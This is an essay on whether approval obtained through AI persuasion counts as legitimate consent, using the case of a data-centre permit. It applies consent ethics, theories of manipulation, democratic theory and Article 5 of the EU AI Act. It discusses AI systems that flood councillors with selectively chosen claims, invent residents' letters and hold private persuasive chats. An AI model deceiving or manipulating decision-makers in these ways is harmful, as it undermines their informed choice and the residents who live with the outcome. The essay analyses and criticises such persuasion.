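Whether a flood of selected facts undermines consent is a matter of degree. In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their medical ethics textbook, Beauchamp and Childress require only substantial understanding, since people rarely understand any decision fully, and they set the threshold according to the kind of decision. To understand a decision about the project well enough, a councillor needs to know that bills would rise, but not what colour the fence would be. The number of claims matters too. An official who approves the project because she cannot get through the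 file has given in rather than consented, even if every page is accurate.

A less demanding account of consent would make almost any permit valid. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. The flooded councillors understand all three. The councillors who read the invented letters arguably do too, since they know they are voting to allow a data centre.

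In *Lies, Control, and Consent*, Bromwich and Millum separate what the consenting person must understand from what the person seeking consent must disclose. They argue that deceptive disclosure can invalidate consent by itself. A company's fraud could then void a building permit even if the councillors who granted it fully understood the plans.

Philosophers disagree about how serious a deception must be to undermine consent. Dougherty, in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, argues that a lie about anything that would have been a deal-breaker for the other person removes consent, however trivial the subject seems to others. *Consent and Deception* replies that some deceptions are less serious than others and need not seriously undermine consent. Both works are about sex, where one person's reasons settle the matter. If a council of 15 approved a project by eight votes to seven, and one of the eight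 had been deceived about parking spaces, a deal-breaker for that member, Dougherty's test would threaten the whole permit. The more lenient view seems better suited to decisions that many people make together, though someone then has to decide which lies are serious.

### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation undermines consent, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, so whether approval obtained by AI persuasion is legitimate consent depends largely on what counts as manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, which affects a person's decision in a way she is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A manipulated person does not fully know why she acted, unlike someone who gives in to an open threat.

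On this view, people can manipulate you using only true statements. Suppose your friends want you to drink less and know that you worry about your weight. They secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will see them, and you stay sober that evening. Everything you read was true, and you may be glad of the result, but your friends steered you without your knowledge.

If the company publishes the complete argument under its own name, councillors can allow for the company's interest. Sending them the same text through a website that claims to be a neutral residents' guide manipulates them, even though the case is complete and accurate. The selective flood may be only partly open. Councillors expect an applicant to leave things out, but they may not know that the applicant used software to search their past speeches and pick each claim to suit them.

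Critics point out that people often manipulate each other openly. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) borrows the case of Janice, whose father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She sees exactly what he is doing but still feels guilty and cancels the trip. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) mentions a 1964 television advertisement for Lyndon Johnson in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion. People often cite it as a classic example of political manipulation, even though it appealed to fear openly.

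Defenders of the hiddenness condition answer that Janice either could not resist, in which case her father coerced her, or could have resisted and acted for a bad reason. Either way, they say, she made the decision herself. These two cases don't seem to cover a guilt trip, which can wear someone down and still leave her more than one option.

Klenk's more general objection is about responsibility. If manipulation must by definition be hidden, influence stops counting as manipulation once the target sees through it, so whether a company manipulated the council would depend on how alert the councillors were. A government that accepted this definition might also prefer teaching the public to spot tricks over restraining the people who use them.

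His own proposal is that manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively when he tries to get a person to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons she may have for doing so. By this definition, a company acts manipulatively if it tests twenty versions of a persuasive chatbot and keeps whichever persuades the most residents, without asking whether that version informs them. This holds even if the winning version happens to give the complete argument.

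A resident who heard the complete argument still has good reasons for her view, and it would be odd to cancel her approval because of how the company chose its software. Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and his account explains manipulative action but leaves open what it is to be manipulated. Careless influence is therefore a better standard for judging the company's conduct than for deciding whether the permit rests on legitimate consent.

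### When someone else did the deceiving

An applicant can benefit from a fraud it did not commit. For example, a trade association might have hired the contractor who invented the residents, without the knowledge of the company that received the permit. Something similar happened in the net neutrality case, where New York's Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fake comments.

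Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for threats. Enoch's *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024) describes a man who agrees to pay a bodyguard only because somebody else is threatening him. Enoch assumes that, barring unusual circumstances, the man owes the money. Millum's *Consent Under Pressure* (2013) argues that an illegitimate threat invalidates consent if it controls the person's decision, no matter who makes it. Kiener's *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion* argues that validity depends on how the recipient of the consent behaves, not on the threat by itself. Bajaj and Tomlin's *Consenting Under Coercion* (2023) rejects the view that such consent can be fully valid and proposes that it is partially valid.

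The bodyguard example helps the innocent company less than the company might hope. The client knows about the threat, and hiring protection is a sensible response, so he would still want the bodyguard if someone explained the whole situation to him again. The deceived councillors sincerely meant to give the company permission, but their sincerity doesn't make up for the information they lacked. If they learned that the residents were invented, they might well want to vote again.

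Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, a person can usually cancel a contract that an outsider's misrepresentation led her to make. She loses that right if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the misrepresentation, and has already given something of value or relied substantially on the deal. By analogy, a company that had no reason to know an outsider's lie had helped win its permit could keep the permit if it had started building, but could lose it if it had only received the approval letter. A company that ignored obvious warning signs would not be protected.

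But a permit differs from a contract because other people live with the result. If the company's innocence protects the permit, residents bear the consequences of a fraud that neither they nor the company committed. Protecting the permit in this way would also reward companies for not asking what their consultants do. It seems fairer for the council to vote again without the false letters and, if it then refuses, to compensate an innocent company for what it has spent. This resembles partial validity, since the permit creates some obligations to the company without settling whether the project goes ahead.

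Renzo (2022) argues that the philosophical debate about consent has focused too much on the person who gives it. Permits support his view, because what deceived councillors owe a company depends on whether the company or an outsider deceived them, even though their state of mind is the same in both cases.

### Good reasons or a fair vote

A councillor votes on behalf of people who never spoke to the AI system, so theories of individual consent do not settle whether her vote binds them. Noggle notes that manipulation seems to undermine the consent that democratic legitimacy depends on. Theorists of democracy disagree about what that consent requires.

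Deliberative theories focus on the reasons behind a decision. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas holds that norms are valid only if everyone affected could agree to them in a rational discussion. In his 1989 essay *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, the American philosopher Joshua Cohen similarly holds that outcomes are legitimate if equals could reach a free and reasoned agreement on them. In his account, participants give reasons for their positions, power and wealth don't determine who is heard, and only the strength of the arguments affects the outcome.

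The complete argument does well by this standard because the councillors can test its reasons against other people's. It does so even though Habermas distinguishes speaking to reach an understanding from speaking to get one's way, and an AI system instructed to win a permit is plainly trying to get its way. The selective flood does badly, since an agreement that depends on nobody mentioning electricity bills would not survive an open discussion. Invented residents do worst, because their letters take up a place in the discussion that belongs to real people.

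Other theorists think a fair procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice in good faith, and that majority voting respects them by giving each an equal say. If a decision counted only when voters had good reasons, someone would need the authority to judge those reasons, and that person would have more say than anyone else. On this view, a referendum that the selective flood helped to win is legitimate as long as each adult had one vote and officials counted the votes honestly.

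A strict version of this view would accept even the invented residents' letters, because those residents cast no ballots. Most proceduralists can avoid that conclusion because they care about equal opportunities to influence a decision before the vote as well as equal votes. A company that writes as 500 people gives itself 500 opportunities instead of one.

David Estlund, an American philosopher of democracy, raised a more basic difficulty for theories that rely on fairness alone. A coin toss also treats everyone equally, yet few people would settle a town's planning decisions that way. They seem to expect the outcome of a vote to depend, at least a little, on the merits of the options. If so, a persuader who makes the outcome independent of the merits damages the vote even without tampering with the ballots.

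Deliberative theory has the opposite weakness, since no real council meets its ideal. Campaigns left out relevant reasons long before AI, so holding councils to that ideal would condemn every past decision without identifying a problem specific to AI. The theory is more useful for comparing a council's decisions before and after a company starts using AI. If the council hears fewer of the relevant reasons afterward, the residents who lost have less reason to accept the permit.

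### Approval as a filter

The instrumental view sets consent aside and considers what approval is for. On this view, a town requires permits to stop bad projects and let good ones through, so whether persuasion is harmful depends on whether it helps or hinders the council in telling the two apart.

Take 100 applications, half for good projects and half for bad ones. These numbers are invented for the example.

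| What AI does | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Share of approved projects that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Supplies better evidence | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| Raises both pass rates by ten points | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Makes every project equally convincing | 45 | 45 | 50% |

When persuasion raises both pass rates by the same ten points, the council approves five more good projects and five more bad ones, the same mix as among all applications. The council still selects good projects better than chance, but less well than before. In the last row, it does no better than drawing lots.

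A weaker filter can still leave the town better off. If a bad project does half as much harm as a good one does good, the ten extra approvals produce a net gain. This matters for technologies that approvers have held back too long, as Amodei believes they did with nuclear power. The instrumental view can therefore justify persuasion that informs nobody, as long as the approver was too strict. But the applicant should not decide whether the approver was too strict, because every applicant has reason to think so.

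The evidence suggests that AI persuasion depends only partly on a proposal's merit. In the first two experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, AI was more persuasive than the human persuaders on all ten policy proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Nobody classed the proposals as good or bad, so this evidence is only suggestive. A better test would have the same AI system argue for a mix of sound and flawed applications, ask planning officers to judge them, and measure how much the approval rate rose for each kind.

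Complete arguments should help the approval process filter out bad projects, because they include the projects' flaws. Large numbers of selective arguments make bad projects harder to tell from good ones, and comments from invented residents can be written in support of any project.

This account gives little reason to object to fraud on behalf of a good project. It also fits some approvers much better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) recounts medicine's shift from trusting that the doctor knows best to putting patients in charge of their own care. A patient may refuse an excellent treatment, and a doctor who tricks her into accepting it wrongs her even if she recovers. A drug regulator has no similar right to refuse an excellent drug. Screening out bad proposals is most of what matters when regulators decide, but it matters far less for patients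 than their right to decide. Voters are like regulators in some ways and like patients in others.

### The defence that all politics is persuasion

Burtell and Woodside begin their article by quoting the American judge Antonin Scalia: "Persuade your fellow citizens it's a good idea and pass a law." Scalia called this the whole point of democracy. Candidates hire speechwriters, charities hire canvassers, and the losing side cannot annul a vote just because its opponents argued better. *Autonomy, Beneficence, and Persuasion* similarly argues that when a patient has refused, legitimate persuasion is the key to obtaining her proper consent. A theory that treated every change of mind under persuasion as suspect would make the first refusal final.

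Courts sometimes annul votes, but not because a campaign was persuasive. In 2019 Switzerland's highest court annulled a referendum on the taxation of married couples because the government had told voters that about 80,000 two-earner couples paid extra tax, when the true number was about 454,000. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election, citing undeclared campaign money and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI. The court did not establish how many votes this had changed, and critics saw the ruling as an attack on the voters' choice.

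The defence therefore applies to the complete argument but not to the invented residents. It is strongest for the selective flood, where it is most needed, because ordinary campaigns are selective too. Critics of AI persuasion have several replies.

Critics may object that AI persuasion at scale can spread the same mistake to a whole electorate. If 200 canvassers talk to a town, they make different errors, which partly cancel out when people vote, whereas a single AI model that talks to everyone can repeat one error to all of them. This is a better objection than size alone, since television also reached millions. There is also no obvious group that would be immune and could correct the rest. The researchers divided participants by demographic, political and psychological traits into 49 overlapping groups, and AI had a statistically clear lead over humans in 45 of them.

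Unequal access is a more familiar complaint, because rich campaigns have always hired better persuaders, but AI could widen the gap. Judging by the debate experiments, a residents' group would be at more than twice the disadvantage against a company with AI as against a team of champion debaters. This inequality is a reason to give the residents access to AI, but it does not show that the people who listened to the company failed to consent.

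A third reply is that the defence wrongly assumes listeners can judge what they hear. Participants could hardly tell accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. This is a serious problem when claims may be false, but it also applies to human persuaders. AI makes it worse mainly by producing more claims than anyone can check.

The most convincing reply is that opponents cannot answer arguments they never see. In court, a lawyer may present a one-sided case because the other side hears it and responds. Opponents can also see and answer a newspaper advertisement. In 1927 the American judge Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for falsehood is more speech, if there is time to expose the falsehood through discussion. When a chatbot holds 10,000 private conversations in the week before a vote, opponents have no record of what it said and no time to respond.

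One-sided advocacy is acceptable when someone else can supply the other side. If an AI submits many selective claims to a public planning file, that should not invalidate a permit, because objectors can read the claims and reply. Making the same claims in thousands of private chats is much harder to defend, even if they are all true.

### What could restore legitimacy

Burtell and Woodside consider banning persuasive AI, identifying AI agents, making AI truthful and using legal remedies, and conclude that none of these would be airtight. Less ambitious measures address the conditions under which people give approval. In Faden and Beauchamp's terms, these are rules for effective consent, which can make autonomous authorisation more likely. But a council could follow all of them and still misunderstand what it had approved.

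Disclosure can remedy concealment, but only if it reveals that an AI wrote the message, who paid for it, and whether software chose it for the recipient. If influence is manipulative only when hidden, full disclosure turns manipulation into open advocacy. On Klenk's view it does not, because a company can openly admit that it never cared whether its chatbot informed anyone. In experiments, labels did little to reduce the effect of AI-written policy messages. This is not necessarily a flaw in labels, since someone who knows the source and still agrees has a better claim to have decided for herself, though a label does not tell her what the message left out.

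Giving opponents equal access to AI deals with omissions more directly, because opponents have a reason to look for what the applicant left out. A council could pay for residents to use the same model as the applicant and require both sides to publish what their systems tell people, so that residents could also answer claims made in private conversations. Equal access doesn't help people who have a stake in the decision but no organisation, such as the future tenants of an unbuilt estate. It also gives officials more claims to check, although they can start with the ones the other side disputes.

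Some experimental evidence supports giving people time to reflect before they vote. Much of the effect of a conversation with AI fades within a month, so a vote held a month after campaigning ended would depend less on who spoke to people last. The wait would add 3% to a project that takes 2.8 years. But the effect of good arguments may fade along with that of bad ones, and nobody has shown that people use the time to think. The company could also keep campaigning during the wait. Preventing this would require a ban on campaigning, which would also silence objectors and would be unlawful in some countries.

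A right to reverse the decision lets people correct a mistake once its effects appear. This suits a rule or a pilot scheme but does much less for a finished data centre or a drug that patients have already taken. A company may also refuse to invest if the council can cancel its permit at any time. A council could reduce these problems by approving one building first and deciding on the rest after residents have seen a year of electricity bills. Even then, people who want to reverse the decision have to campaign against a project that already employs their neighbours.

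Together, these repairs would put a council that had been flooded with selective information in a much better position to authorise the project. They would not make a vote valid if it had depended on letters from invented residents. The council would have to discard those letters and decide again.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some forms of AI manipulation outright. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a case must meet all of them:

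- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to her, to another person or to a group.

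A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, and it too requires significant harm.

The harm condition makes the article much narrower than the philosophical accounts. For Susser and colleagues, manipulation damages a person's autonomy even if she loses nothing else. Under Article 5, distorting her decision does not itself count as the harm. The Act's introductory text refers to important adverse effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. If invented residents led a council to approve a harmless warehouse, the council would have lost control of its decision, but the ban would probably not apply.

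The article might not apply to the data centre either. Suppose the project adds €30 a year to the bills of 40,000 households. The total is €1.2 million a year, but no household loses much. The article mentions harm to groups without saying whether many small losses add up to a significant one. Someone would also have to prove that the letters changed the vote or were meant to. Nobody managed to prove such an effect for the Southern California gas heaters.

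The complete argument falls outside the ban, and the selective flood probably does too. Under the Act's introductory text, common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The Act also classes AI systems meant to influence elections or referendums as high-risk, which allows them but imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. This category does not cover a councillor's vote on a permit or a regulator's decision on a drug, because neither is an election or referendum.

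### The insult of calling approval illegitimate

People who dislike a decision can use any of these theories to dismiss it. An opponent of the data centre can say that the residents who support it do not really support it, because an AI gave them the idea. But some of those residents may have weighed the jobs against the noise and decided they wanted the jobs.

Beauchamp and Childress warn against similar reasoning in medicine. A Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion because of beliefs he grew up with. Their chapter *Respect for Autonomy* argues that if doctors called his refusal non-autonomous for that reason, many other choices that rest on confidence in an institution would be equally unworthy of respect. The chapter also rejects theories that count a choice as autonomous only if the person has reflected on her own desires. Hardly anyone does this when choosing a snack, and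 many voters do not do it when choosing a candidate. Most ordinary decisions would fail this standard, so it cannot identify the decisions that AI persuasion has made non-autonomous.

The charge of manipulation can also be made against votes that reject a project. After the local votes against data centres in November 2026, a developer could claim that exaggerated stories about water use had manipulated voters, and could cite the same research on how poorly people detect false claims. Anyone who would reject that argument from the developer should hesitate to use it against residents who vote yes.

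To make a fair accusation, the accuser should point to a specific defect, such as a false figure, a hidden sponsor or a letter from someone who does not exist. It should also be an accusation the accuser would accept if the vote had gone the other way. The council can usually tell the people who gave their approval what was false or hidden and ask them again. If they still want the data centre, their approval stands.
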